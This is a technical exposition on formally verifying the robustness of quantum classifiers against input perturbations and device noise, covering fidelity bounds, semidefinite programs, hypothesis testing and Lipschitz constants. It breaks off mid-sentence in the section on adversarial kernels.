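# Formal robustness verification of quantum classifiers under device noise

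## Quantum classifiers, device noise and what a robustness check proves

A quantum classifier is a program for a quantum computer that sorts inputs into categories. It represents each input as a quantum state, runs the state through a circuit and measures the result. It repeats this many times and uses the most frequent outcome as the label. The inputs can be ordinary data, such as images of handwritten digits or the records of loan applicants, or quantum states from a physics experiment. As with neural networks, training adjusts the circuit's settings until the classifier labels a set of known examples correctly.

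Like neural networks, quantum classifiers can label an input differently after a small change to it. Formal verification, which proves properties of programs instead of testing them on samples, can establish limits on this effect. A local check determines whether any input sufficiently similar to a given one could receive a different label. A global check determines how far apart the outputs can be for any two similar inputs. Both prove properties of a mathematical model of the classifier. Today's quantum processors make errors throughout a computation, so a useful model must include them.

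### One input, step by step

The qubit is the basic unit of quantum data. Its state has the form a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes and |a|² + |b|² = 1. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring a single qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², so even a perfect quantum computer returns random outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Computing* (Bennink, Burkovska and colleagues, 2026) describes every quantum computation as, at its core, a problem of statistical inference.

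Classical data must first be encoded as the amplitudes of a quantum state. In *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers*, Guan, Fang and Ying (2020) used amplitude encoding. They shrank images of the digits 3 and 6 to 16 × 16 pixels, scaled the 256 grey values so that their squares sum to one, and used them as the amplitudes of an 8-qubit state. For models of income and credit risk in *Verifying Fairness in Quantum Machine Learning*, Guan, Fang and Ying (2022) gave each feature its own qubit and rotated that qubit by an angle proportional to the feature's value.

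The smallest classifier in the 2020 paper has a single qubit. Its inputs cluster around two states of the form cos(t/2)|0⟩ + sin(t/2)|1⟩, with t = 1 at the centre of category a and t = 1.23 at the centre of category b. The circuit's only gate adds a trained angle of 0.4835 to t. Outcome 0 means "a" and outcome 1 means "b". The gate moves the centre of category a to t = 1.4835, where the probability of outcome 0 is cos²(1.4835/2), or about 54.4%, so the label is a by a small margin. The centre of category b moves to t = 1.7135 and gives outcome 1 in 57.1% of runs.

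This example assumes that the state is known exactly (a "pure" state). Often it is not, and a density matrix then takes the place of the list of amplitudes. If the qubits are in state |ψₖ⟩ with probability pₖ, the density matrix is

ρ = Σₖ pₖ |ψₖ⟩⟨ψₖ|,

a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix with no negative eigenvalues and with diagonal entries that sum to one. Those diagonal entries are the probabilities of the measurement outcomes, and the off-diagonal ones record the potential for interference. Different mixtures can have the same density matrix. An even mixture of |0⟩ and (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, for instance, has the same matrix as a mixture of one part |1⟩ to five parts (3|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√10. No measurement can tell the two mixtures apart, so a proof about the matrix covers both. The matrix also grows quickly: 8 qubits need 256 rows, and 20 qubits need about a million.

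An ideal gate is a unitary matrix U (a reversible, length-preserving one) and turns ρ into UρU†, where U† is the conjugate transpose. A noisy circuit needs a more general map, a channel, of the form

ℰ(ρ) = Σₖ Eₖ ρ Eₖ†, with Σₖ Eₖ†Eₖ = I.

The matrices Eₖ are the Kraus operators of the channel, and the condition on the right keeps the total probability at one. An ideal gate is the special case with a single Kraus operator. Unlike neural networks, channels are linear, which makes an exact robustness calculation possible.

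The last step is measurement. Each label c has a matrix M_c, and the probability of c is p_c = tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The classifier outputs the label with the largest p_c. A single run, or shot, yields one outcome and destroys the state, so estimating these probabilities takes many fresh copies of the input. If the top label has probability 54.4%, its lead over one half reaches three standard errors after roughly 1,200 shots. The definitions below assume the probabilities are known exactly.

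### Random errors and systematic ones

Three one-qubit channels recur throughout the literature. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *VeriQR*, which introduces a software tool for robustness verification, write them as follows:

- Bit flip: ℰ(ρ) = (1 − p)ρ + p XρX
- Phase flip: ℰ(ρ) = (1 − p)ρ + p ZρZ
- Depolarizing: ℰ(ρ) = (1 − p)ρ + (p/3)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ)

Here X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, Z reverses the sign of the amplitude of |1⟩, and Y does both, up to a constant factor. The probability that an error occurs is p. The fairness paper by Guan and colleagues defines the depolarizing channel differently, as (1 − p)ρ + pI/2, which gives each of the three errors probability p/4 instead of p/3. A noise level of 0.05 in VeriQR is therefore equivalent to about 0.067 in the fairness paper.

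In the one-qubit classifier, a bit flip just before the measurement moves the 54.4% probability towards 50%, but it stays above 50% as long as the flip probability p is below 50%. A phase flip at the same point does not affect the outcomes.

These channels describe incoherent noise, which comes from uncontrolled contact between the qubits and their surroundings. Coherent errors arise when a miscalibrated gate rotates the qubit slightly too far, by the same amount every time. The resulting operation is still unitary, but it differs from the intended one. *Coherent versus stochastic error injection on a repetition-code logical qubit* (van der Meer, Serra-Peralta and colleagues, 2026) compares a bit-flip channel with flip probability p to an over-rotation by an angle θ. The two have the same average fidelity when p = sin²(θ/2), but the worst-case error grows in proportion to p for the random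 flip and to √p for the rotation.

This difference can determine which label a classifier assigns. If the trained gate in the one-qubit example over-rotates by 0.087 radians (five degrees), the centre of category a moves exactly onto the boundary, at 50%. A random flip with the same average fidelity (p ≈ 0.002) lowers the probability only from 54.36% to 54.34%.

Coherent errors can also grow with the square of a circuit's length in the worst case, according to *Correcting coherent quantum errors by going with the flow* (2026), whereas incoherent noise lowers fidelity roughly in proportion to circuit depth. However, when van der Meer and colleagues injected both kinds of error into an error-correction experiment on a superconducting chip, they did not see the gap that their simulations predicted. They suspect that small drifts in the qubits' frequencies had randomised the coherent errors.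 Still, a verification run that includes only the three standard channels omits coherent errors, the kind that most easily moves an input across a decision boundary. VeriQR accepts user-supplied Kraus operators, so users can add a coherent error manually.

### Three things called noise

Papers on this subject use the word "noise" for errors inside the circuit, an imperfectly prepared input, and a deliberate change by an attacker, but these play different roles in a robustness check.

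Errors inside the circuit are part of the channel ℰ, and so part of the model being verified. VeriQR, for example, inserts random noise at random points in the circuit and any user-specified noise at the end before it starts the check. The check then treats this noise as a fixed part of the classifier, like its gates.

The perturbations that a robustness check guards against include preparation errors, in which the apparatus delivers a state σ near the intended input ρ. Guan and colleagues interpret ε, the size of the permitted perturbation, as a bound on this error. They cite single-qubit preparation with a fidelity of 99.99%, which corresponds to ε = 0.0001.

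The robustness check treats deliberate and accidental changes alike because it covers every state σ within ε of ρ, whatever produced it. Guan and colleagues name the environment, rather than a human, as the usual attacker of a quantum classifier. The two cases can still call for different sets of σ. Lin and colleagues recommend pure states for human attacks on classical data and mixed states for quantum noise. In hybrid image classifiers, which combine a quantum circuit with a neural network, *QShield* (2026) points out that the attacker changes pixels, while the circuit receives only a learned or projected version of the image. A guarantee about quantum states therefore gives little information about robustness to pixel changes unless we know how the encoding maps pixels to states.

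If the ideal circuit is unitary, circuit errors can be treated as input errors. Mathematically applying the inverse of the ideal circuit to the noisy output gives an input σ that would have produced the same output on a perfect machine. Unitary gates preserve fidelity, so σ is exactly as far from ρ as the noisy output is from the ideal one. A check of the noiseless circuit therefore also covers unknown circuit noise, provided its total effect stays within ε. This condition is hard to meet, because a hundred gates with an infidelity of 0.001 each give a total of roughly 0.1, while the thresholds in the 2020 paper range from 0.0001 to 0.004.

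### How close is close

The thresholds above are infidelities. The fidelity of two states is

F(ρ, σ) = (tr √(√ρ σ √ρ))²,

which for pure states reduces to the squared overlap |⟨ψ|φ⟩|². The infidelity is 1 − F. It is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart perfectly.

The main alternative is the trace distance, T(ρ, σ) = ½ tr|ρ − σ|, or half the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of ρ − σ. If a single copy of a state is equally likely to be ρ or σ, the best possible measurement identifies it correctly with probability ½ + ½T. This is closely related to classification because a classifier is itself a measurement. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a robustness condition: if even the best test does badly at telling two states apart, the classifier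 gives both the same label.

Guan and colleagues prefer infidelity, 1 − F, because a classifier's label depends on many copies of the input. On their account, the relevant quantity is the number of copies an observer would need to distinguish ρ from σ. With N copies, the chance of a wrong guess shrinks like e^(−CN), and for close states the rate C lies between (1 − F)/2 and 1 − F. Infidelity therefore determines the required number of copies to within a factor of two. For an infidelity of 0.01 and an error chance of the order of e^(−100), the observer needs between 10,000 and 20,000 copies.

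A trace distance of 0.01 determines the number far less precisely. The paper gives a range of 10,051 to one million, but this is off by a factor of two at each end, and its inequalities give about 5,000 to 2 million. The correction strengthens the paper's argument. That argument is strongest when many copies are available, though, and for a system that acts on a few shots, the trace distance seems at least as natural.

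Researchers still use both trace distance and infidelity, so a robustness threshold means little unless it specifies the measure. For pure states, the trace distance is T = √(1 − F), where F is the fidelity, so an infidelity (1 − F) of 0.0001 corresponds to a trace distance of 0.01.

### Local and global robustness

An adversarial example for a correctly classified input ρ is a state σ with infidelity at most ε from ρ and a different label. The classifier is locally robust at ρ for that ε if no such state exists. The robustness radius of ρ is the smallest infidelity at which some state gets a different label. In the one-qubit classifier, the nearest state on the boundary lies 0.087 radians from the centre of category a, which makes the radius about 0.0019, or about nineteen times the preparation error of 0.0001.

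The most recent survey, *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026), describes the radius correctly in words, but its formal definition mistakenly gives the largest infidelity among states with the same label. For the one-qubit example, this would give 0.998 instead of 0.0019. The theorem used in the survey to compute the radius correctly takes the minimum over states with a different label.

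Robust accuracy is the share of a dataset's correctly classified inputs that are locally robust at a chosen ε. It excludes misclassified inputs, so a classifier with mediocre accuracy can still have a robust accuracy of 100%.

Global robustness compares every pair of nearby input states, without a fixed reference input. Guan and colleagues introduced it for quantum models as a form of fairness, based on the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. A model is (ε, δ)-globally robust if any two states within trace distance ε give outcome distributions within total variation distance δ, that is, ½ Σ_c |p_c − q_c| ≤ δ. This property holds exactly when δ ≥ K*ε, where K* is the model's Lipschitz constant.

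The definition concerns probabilities rather than labels because no useful classifier could assign the same label to both states in every close pair. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and some close pairs fall on opposite sides of it. A globally robust model can therefore still change its label near the boundary.

### What a positive answer proves

A verifier can report that it has proved robustness, found a counterexample, or reached no conclusion, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes for the classical case. By the definitions in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a robustness verifier is sound if every input it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust input.

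A robustness check can be sound or complete without being both. An attack program that searches for adversarial examples and reports "robust" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because the search may have missed one. A verifier that relies on a conservative bound is sound but incomplete. It fails to certify some robust inputs, so it underestimates robust accuracy, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains for neural networks.

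The VeriQR paper uses "sound" and "complete" in an unusual way. Its abstract calls the tool's exact algorithms "sound and complete", which is standard, but calls the faster, under-approximating local check "complete". That check certifies an input only when a quick bound on the radius is large enough, and Lin and colleagues write that inputs which fail the bound may still be robust, so in common usage the check is sound but incomplete. Perhaps they had the detection of non-robust inputs in mind, since the check flags all of those, along with some robust ones.

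Soundness also holds only relative to the model. Szász and colleagues showed this for ordinary neural networks, where verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the deployed network uses rounded numbers. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. For a quantum classifier, the corresponding gap is between the modelled channel ℰ and the processor's actual noise. *Bug or Noise?* (2026) reports that relaxation times, which measure how long a qubit holds its energy, can vary by a factor of two to three within hours on superconducting chips. A channel that an operator fits in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon, and a proof based on it does not account for the change.

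## Proofs about a single input: the quick bound and the exact radius

If the modelled channel ℰ is correct, a verifier can calculate how far an input state can move before its label changes. The quick bound uses only the input's outcome probabilities to give a distance within which the label cannot change. A semidefinite program gives the exact robustness radius, but it needs the classifier's full matrices.

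### The quick bound

Let p₁ be the probability of the assigned label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Guan and colleagues proved that a state keeps the input's label if its infidelity from the input is less than

½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

The proof starts from a general property of fidelity: no channel can lower it. If two states pass through the same circuit, they come out at least as similar as they went in. A measurement also counts as a channel, with a list of probabilities as its output, and for two such lists the fidelity is (Σ_c √(p_c q_c))². So if the input ρ gives probabilities p_c and the changed state σ gives probabilities q_c, then

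Σ_c √(p_c q_c) ≥ √F(ρ, σ).

The rest is geometry. Let u be the vector with entries √p_c and v the vector with entries √q_c. Both have length one, because probabilities sum to one, and the sum on the left is their dot product. If σ gets a different label, some rival class k has q_k ≥ q₁. Now let w be the unit vector with 1/√2 in position 1, −1/√2 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The component of u along w is (√p₁ − √p_k)/√2, which is positive or zero, while the component of v along w is negative or zero. These two components therefore add nothing positive to the dot product. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining parts of u and v add at most the product of their lengths, so

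u·v ≤ √(1 − ½(√p₁ − √p_k)²).

Squaring this and combining it with the first inequality shows that the infidelity between ρ and σ is at least ½(√p₁ − √p_k)². This expression is smallest when k is the runner-up class, and that smallest value is the quick bound. Guan and colleagues derive the same bound by using Lagrange multipliers to find the closest distribution in which the top class ties with another.

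A tie is possible at exactly this distance, so the 2020 lemma requires a strict inequality. The later survey by Guan and Ying includes the endpoint, which is safe only if the classifier breaks ties in favour of the original label.

For example, directly measuring a qubit in the state √0.8|0⟩ + √0.2|1⟩ gives the two outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the quick bound is ½(√0.8 − √0.2)² = 0.1. The equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 lies on the decision boundary because it gives each outcome half the time. Its squared overlap with the input is (√0.8 + √0.2)²/2 = 0.9, so its infidelity with the input is 0.1, and no larger bound would be correct for this input.

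With only two classes, the formula simplifies to ½ − √(p₁(1 − p₁)):

| Probability of the label | Quick bound (infidelity) |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0001 |
| 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 0.60 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 | 0.042 |
| 0.80 | 0.100 |
| 0.90 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 |

Near the decision boundary, the bound is roughly the square of the amount by which the label's probability exceeds 0.5, so halving this excess divides the bound by four. A label probability of 51% is just enough to cover the preparation error of 0.0001 mentioned earlier. Covering an infidelity of 0.01 requires about 60%.

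### When the quick bound is the exact radius

The quick bound equals the robustness radius whenever the input is pure, the circuit is noiseless and the measurement is projective. A projective measurement assigns each label its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others. To prove the equality, it is enough to construct a state whose distance from the input equals the bound and for which the top two classes are equally likely.

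Let U be the circuit and |ψ⟩ the input. Just before the measurement, the state is

U|ψ⟩ = Σ_c √p_c |φ_c⟩,

where |φ_c⟩ is a unit vector in the subspace of label c. The construction has three steps:

1. Replace the coefficients √p₁ and √p₂ by their average, (√p₁ + √p₂)/2, and leave the others alone.
2. Rescale the result to length one.
3. Apply the inverse circuit U† to find the input that produces this state.

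Before rescaling, the new vector has squared length N = 1 − ½(√p₁ − √p₂)², and its dot product with the original vector is also N. After rescaling, the squared overlap is N²/N = N. The inverse circuit preserves overlaps, so the new input has an infidelity of 1 − N from |ψ⟩, which is the quick bound. An arbitrarily small further push towards the runner-up changes the label. (If p₂ = 0, any unit vector in the runner-up's subspace can serve as |φ₂⟩.)

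For a classifier that assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three labels, the bound is about 0.013. The constructed state has probabilities of roughly 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

This construction gives a classifier and input whose radius equals the quick bound for any list of outcome probabilities. A better guarantee therefore needs more information about the circuit or the input than the probabilities alone. That information can help a great deal when the circuit is noisy, because a noisy channel can push two different states closer together. The output fidelity may then be well above the input fidelity, and the true radius may be larger than the quick bound.

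### The exact radius as a semidefinite program

To find the exact radius, Guan and colleagues search over all possible states σ. Suppose the input ρ has label l. For each rival label k, they minimise the infidelity 1 − F(ρ, σ) under three constraints:

- **σ ⪰ 0.** The matrix σ has no negative eigenvalues.
- **tr(σ) = 1.** Together with the previous constraint, this makes σ a density matrix.
- **tr[(M_l − M_k) ℰ(σ)] ≤ 0.** After the circuit has acted on σ, label k is at least as probable as label l.

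The robustness radius is the smallest of the minima over all rival labels k. Label k does not have to beat every other label, because l loses its lead once any rival ties with it. If no state satisfies the constraints for some k, the paper sets that minimum to infinity.

The third constraint looks complicated because it contains the whole circuit, but it is linear in σ. If the channel has Kraus operators E_j, the constraint is tr(A_k σ) ≤ 0, where

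A_k = Σ_j E_j†(M_l − M_k)E_j.

A verifier can calculate A_k once and use it for every input with label l. The problem depends on the circuit, including all its noise, only through this matrix.

In the 0.8/0.2 example there is no circuit, so A_k is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. The constraint requires σ's first diagonal entry to be no larger than its second. At the optimum both equal one half, and the infidelity is 0.5 − 0.8x, where x is the real part of the off-diagonal entry. Because σ is positive semidefinite, x is at most one half, so the minimum infidelity is 0.1, attained at the equal superposition.

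The problem is convex because its objective is convex and any mixture of two allowed states is also allowed. A mixture of density matrices is a density matrix, and if two states satisfy a linear inequality, so does their mixture. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. By contrast, the nonlinear layers of an ordinary neural network generally make the problem nonconvex, and verifying even simple properties of such networks can be NP-complete.

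A semidefinite program also needs a linear objective. If the input is pure, the fidelity is ⟨ψ|σ|ψ⟩, which is already linear in σ. For a mixed input, the formula contains matrix square roots, so Guan and colleagues express the fidelity as a semidefinite program of its own. *Simpler semidefinite programs for completely bounded norms* (Watrous, 2012) gives a short version, which maximizes the real part of tr(X) over matrices X for which the block matrix with rows (ρ, X) and (X†, σ) is positive semidefinite. This constraint holds exactly when X = √ρ K √σ for some matrix K that does not lengthen any vector. The maximum over K is therefore the trace norm of √ρ√σ, which equals √F(ρ, σ).

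The block matrix depends linearly on σ, so a solver can vary σ and X together. It maximises the real part of tr(X) under the three constraints above and the block condition. The minimum infidelity for that rival is one minus the square of this maximum.

### The solution is an adversarial example

The solver returns both the minimum and the state σ that attains it. If the minimum is at most ε, σ is a counterexample to robustness. In the 0.8/0.2 example, σ is the equal superposition. The minimising state usually lies on the boundary, where two labels tie, and the algorithm counts a tie as a failure. Mixing in a small amount of a state that the classifier clearly assigns to the rival label breaks the tie and changes the label.

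A verifier that only needs to decide whether an input is robust for a fixed ε can solve a simpler version of the problem. It adds 1 − F(ρ, σ) ≤ ε to the constraints and checks whether any state satisfies them all. The input is ε-robust if no such state exists for any rival class.

Numerical solvers stop at an approximate optimum. The infidelity of any allowed σ is only an upper bound on the radius, so the value a solver reports may be slightly too large, and an input could pass the check when it should fail. A sound verifier therefore needs a lower bound on the radius.

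The dual problem provides one. Every semidefinite program has a dual, and as Watrous sets out, any allowed solution of the dual bounds the optimum of the original problem. For a pure input |ψ⟩, the dual has a simple form. Choose any number μ ≥ 0 and find the largest eigenvalue of

|ψ⟩⟨ψ| − μA_k.

No allowed state can have a fidelity above this eigenvalue, because the term −μ tr(A_k σ) is never negative for an allowed σ. One minus the eigenvalue is therefore a lower bound on the distance to rival k, and the μ that minimizes the eigenvalue makes this bound exact whenever some state satisfies the constraints.

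In the 0.8/0.2 example, the best choice is μ = 0.3. The matrix then has diagonal entries of 0.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.4. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.9, which confirms the radius of 0.1. The corresponding eigenvector is again the equal superposition. Anyone can check this certificate without trusting the solver that found μ.

### Searching only among pure states

The program above allows σ to be a mixed state, even if the input is pure. For attacks on classical data, which produce only pure states, Guan and colleagues set up a separate problem, in which the search runs over state vectors |φ⟩:

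minimise 1 − |⟨φ|ψ⟩|², subject to ⟨φ|φ⟩ = 1 and ⟨φ|A_k|φ⟩ ≤ 0.

The set of pure states is not convex, since an even mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ is not pure. Restricting the problem to pure states therefore turns it from a semidefinite program into a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), in which the objective and constraints are all quadratic in the unknown vector. QCQPs are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. The 2020 paper calls the pure-state problem "much harder" for this reason, and the 2026 survey repeats the warning.

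This particular QCQP is easy to solve, however. The appendix to the 2020 paper suggests there may be a polynomial-time method and leaves it to future research, but the optimisation literature already contained the necessary result. *On the tightness of an SDP relaxation for homogeneous QCQP* (Ai, Liang and Yuan, 2023) reviews earlier work showing that a complex QCQP with two quadratic constraints has the same optimum as its semidefinite relaxation, the program obtained by allowing mixed states. The pure-state problem for one rival has exactly two constraints, so this result applies.

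The argument uses a decomposition theorem that Ai and colleagues restate. If the semidefinite program returns a mixed state σ of rank r, the theorem splits σ into an equal mixture of r pure states, each with the same expectation value of A_k as σ, tr(A_k σ). Each pure state therefore satisfies the constraints. Their average fidelity to |ψ⟩ equals the fidelity of σ, so at least one of them is as close to |ψ⟩ as σ is. The theorem also gives a polynomial-time method for finding the decomposition.

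For a pure input, restricting an attacker to pure states does not increase the robustness radius. This remains true if the circuit is noisy, because A_k can be any Hermitian matrix. A verifier can solve the semidefinite program and extract a pure adversarial example from the solution, without a general QCQP solver.

The problem is harder when an attacker wants one specific label k, because k must then score higher than every other label, and each additional label adds a constraint. For four complex constraints, enough for a targeted attack on a four-label classifier, Ai and colleagues give a test that determines from the solver's output whether the relaxation is exact. Amplitude-encoded images also add constraints, because pixel values cannot be negative. A 16 × 16 image adds 256 sign constraints, which the two-constraint result does not cover.

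### Cost and the two-stage algorithm

In the worst case, an interior-point solver (the standard kind for semidefinite programs) takes time proportional to N^6.5, where N = 2ⁿ is the dimension of an n-qubit state. Each added qubit therefore multiplies the worst-case time by about 91, and going from 8 qubits to 20 multiplies it by about 3 × 10²³. A classifier with |C| labels needs |C| − 1 programs per input.

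Guan and colleagues call the method efficient because its complexity is polynomial in N. This is a fair description for amplitude encoding, which stores N pixel values in log₂N qubits, so the complexity is polynomial in the number of pixels. If each feature has its own qubit, the complexity is exponential in the number of features, and the contrast with NP-complete verification of neural networks is much weaker.

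For pure inputs, the exponent of 6.5 is also too high. The dual problem above has only one unknown, μ, and the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of μ, so a one-dimensional search can find the best value. Each step requires an eigenvalue calculation that takes time of order N³. This makes verification possible for a few more qubits, but the time still grows exponentially because the matrices double in size with every qubit.

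The quick bound takes less computation than the semidefinite program, although published estimates of its running time differ. The 2020 paper gives N³ per label, the time needed to multiply two N × N matrices. Guan and Ying give N⁵, because a general noisy channel can have up to N² Kraus operators, each of which needs its own matrix multiplications. The N³ estimate suits a noiseless circuit. Neither estimate applies on a quantum processor, because repeated runs provide estimates of the probabilities directly, with a statistical error that a certificate must take into account.

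Guan and colleagues combine the two methods to calculate a classifier's robust accuracy at a chosen ε. For each correctly classified input, their algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the two largest outcome probabilities, p₁ and p₂.
2. If ½(√p₁ − √p₂)² > ε, certify the input and move on.
3. Otherwise, solve the semidefinite program for every rival label.
4. If the smallest minimum is greater than ε, certify the input. If not, store the minimising state as an adversarial example.

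The screening step never certifies an input that is not robust, so in exact arithmetic the combined algorithm is both sound and complete. Screening saves time if most inputs are far from the decision boundary. VeriQR's faster check stops after step 2.

For pure inputs, a noiseless circuit and a projective measurement, the quick bound is already exact, so the semidefinite program should not certify any more inputs. The one-qubit classifier in the 2020 paper meets these conditions. At ε = 0.001, however, the quick bound failed to certify 95 of the classifier's 800 training inputs, and the semidefinite program then certified 15 of those 95. Solver tolerance is one possible explanation, since an approximate minimum can overstate the radius.

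### The hypothesis-testing route

*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* reaches a similar guarantee by treating the classifier as a statistical test. Suppose an observer receives either the original state ρ or a changed state σ and must decide which. A test is a matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Its false-alarm probability, tr(ρM), is the chance of answering "changed" when the state is ρ, and its miss probability, 1 − tr(σM), is the chance of answering "original" when the state is σ. Let β(a) be the smallest miss probability among tests whose false-alarm probability is at most a.

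Now suppose the classifier gives ρ its label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, where p_A > p_B. The theorem guarantees that σ gets the same label if

β(1 − p_A) + β(p_B) > 1.

The proof reads two tests off the classifier:

- Answer "changed" whenever the outcome is not the original label. The false-alarm probability is at most 1 − p_A, and the miss probability is the original label's probability on σ. That probability is therefore at least β(1 − p_A).
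- Answer "changed" whenever the outcome is a particular rival label. The false-alarm probability is at most p_B, and the miss probability is one minus the rival's probability on σ. The rival's probability is therefore at most 1 − β(p_B).

If the two values of β sum to more than one, the original label is still the most probable. When p_A + p_B = 1, as with two labels whose probabilities are known exactly, the condition simplifies to β(1 − p_A) > ½. Finding β means solving a small semidefinite program, whose solutions have a known form built from the eigenvectors of σ − tρ for a suitable number t.

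The paper also proves that the condition is tight if p_A + p_B = 1, meaning that for every σ that violates it, some classifier has the stated probabilities on ρ but gives σ a different label. The proof constructs this classifier from the optimal test. "Optimal" in the paper's title therefore means the best guarantee that holds for every classifier with these probabilities. A particular classifier may have a larger radius, which Guan and colleagues' semidefinite program can find.

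A one-qubit example from the paper illustrates the difference. The original state is |0⟩, with p_A = 0.9, and the changed state is at an angle of π/3 from it, which is an infidelity of 0.25. The best test has a miss probability of about 0.44, which is below one half, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The paper says that its example classifier gives the two states different labels, but with the stated angles, that classifier gives the changed state the original label with probability 0.83. The tightness theorem guarantees only that some classifier with the same 0.9 probability on |0⟩ would change the label.

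To compare the theorem with the quick bound, we need it in terms of fidelity. For p_A + p_B = 1, it guarantees the label if

F(ρ, σ) > ½ + √(p_A(1 − p_A)).

The corresponding infidelity is ½ − √(p_A(1 − p_A)), which is the two-class quick bound. For p_A = 0.8, it equals 0.1. The result also holds for mixed states, because any mixed state is part of a pure state on a larger system, and these pure states can be chosen to have the same fidelity as the mixed states.

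The paper also derives guarantees in trace distance. No outcome probability can change by more than the trace distance T, so the gap between two labels shrinks by at most 2T. The label is therefore safe if T < (p_A − p_B)/2, which is 0.3 in the 0.8/0.2 example. A mixed state with diagonal entries of 0.5 and the original off-diagonal entries of 0.4 reaches this limit. The equal superposition is farther away in trace distance, at 0.316, but closer in infidelity, at 0.1 compared with 0.18 for the mixed state, so the nearest state on the decision boundary depends on the measure of distance.

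With more than two labels, p_A + p_B can be less than one, and the two guarantees no longer agree. The hypothesis-testing paper gives a longer formula for this case, which simplifies to a safe infidelity of

½(1 − √(p_A p_B) − √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))).

For p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.053, while the quick bound is 0.076. The quick bound is larger whenever p_A + p_B < 1. To see why, let r = 1 − p_A − p_B and s = √(p_A p_B). The quick bound exceeds the other by ½(√(r + s²) − r − s), which is positive if r > 0 and p_A + p_B > 2s. The last inequality holds for any two unequal probabilities.

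The paper leaves open whether its hypothesis-testing condition is still tight when p_A + p_B < 1, and this comparison shows that it is not. Suppose a classifier gives a pure input one label with probability 0.5 and five others with probability 0.1 each. A pure state at an infidelity of 0.06 from that input violates the condition, but the quick bound guarantees that every classifier with these probabilities for the input gives this state the original label, so the counterexample that tightness requires cannot exist.

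The condition is stricter than necessary because it combines two worst cases, the measurement that most reduces the original label's probability and the measurement that most increases the rival's. For pure states, each corresponds to a projector onto a single vector in the plane spanned by the two states, and the two vectors are perpendicular only if p_A + p_B = 1. A classifier's measurement matrices must sum to the identity, so they cannot include two projectors onto vectors that are not perpendicular. No single classifier can therefore reach both extremes if other labels have any probability.

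## Proofs about all inputs: the Lipschitz constant

A verifier has to repeat a local check for every input in a dataset. The global check needs no dataset because it depends only on the Lipschitz constant K*, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of states. Guan and colleagues showed how to compute K* in their 2022 paper on fairness.

### The pass condition

A model passes the global check for thresholds ε (on the inputs) and δ (on the outputs) exactly when

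δ ≥ K*ε.

If K* is 0.9, for example, two states at a distance of 0.01 can give distributions that differ by 0.009 but no more.

K* is at most 1, because no measurement can separate two states by more than their trace distance. Every model therefore passes when δ ≥ ε, and K* matters only when δ is smaller than ε.

Lin and colleagues omit K* from their formal statement of the problem and print the condition as δ ≥ ε, which is too strict when K* is below 1. It would reject a model with K* = 0.9 at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0095, although the model is robust at those thresholds. The same paper gives the correct condition when it describes what the VeriQR tool computes. One cannot tell from the published results which condition the tool applied, because none of the 36 test cases has a δ between K*ε and ε, so both conditions give the same verdict in every case.

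### From all pairs of states to two eigenvalues

There are infinitely many pairs of states, but Guan and colleagues reduce the search to an eigenvalue calculation. The argument has four steps:

1. **Group the labels.** The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of labels. Call this set A.
2. **Move the circuit into the measurement.** The probability of label c is tr(M_c ℰ(ρ)), which equals tr(W_c ρ) for the matrix W_c = Σ_j E_j†M_cE_j. Adding up W_c over the labels in A gives a matrix W_A, and the probability of the whole set is tr(W_A ρ).
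3. **Remove what the two states share.** Any difference ρ − σ can be written as T(ρ₊ − ρ₋), where T is the trace distance and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are perfectly distinguishable states. Dividing the output change by T leaves tr(W_A ρ₊) − tr(W_A ρ₋).
4. **Maximise.** The first of these terms is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_A, and the second is at least the smallest. The corresponding eigenvectors reach both limits.

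The result is

K* = max_A [λ_max(W_A) − λ_min(W_A)],

where the maximum runs over all sets of labels. The largest eigenvalue of W_A is the highest probability that any input state can give to the set A, and the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest. K* is therefore the widest range over which a change of input can move the probability of a set of labels.

The semidefinite program for the local radius uses the same matrices, since its constraint matrix A_k is W_l − W_k. It also needs the input state, whereas K* depends only on the classifier. Once K* is known, a verifier can check any ε and δ with one multiplication.

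Information theorists call K* the trace norm contraction coefficient. Delsol, Fawzi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Aspects of the Trace Norm Contraction Coefficient*, relate it to sending one bit through a noisy channel. Suppose a sender encodes the bit as one of two input states, and a receiver sees only the classifier's measurement outcome. With the best choice of states, the receiver identifies the bit correctly with probability ½ + ½K*. The receiver is therefore always right when K* = 1 and can only guess when K* = 0.

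### The adversarial kernel

Let |ψ⟩ and |φ⟩ be the eigenvectors for the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the best W_A, with density matrices ψ and φ. Guan and colleagues call this pair a "bias kernel", and Lin and colleagues call it an "adversarial kernel".

The two states are orthogonal, so their trace distance is 1, far more than any useful ε. To get a close pair, mix each of them with the same third state σ:

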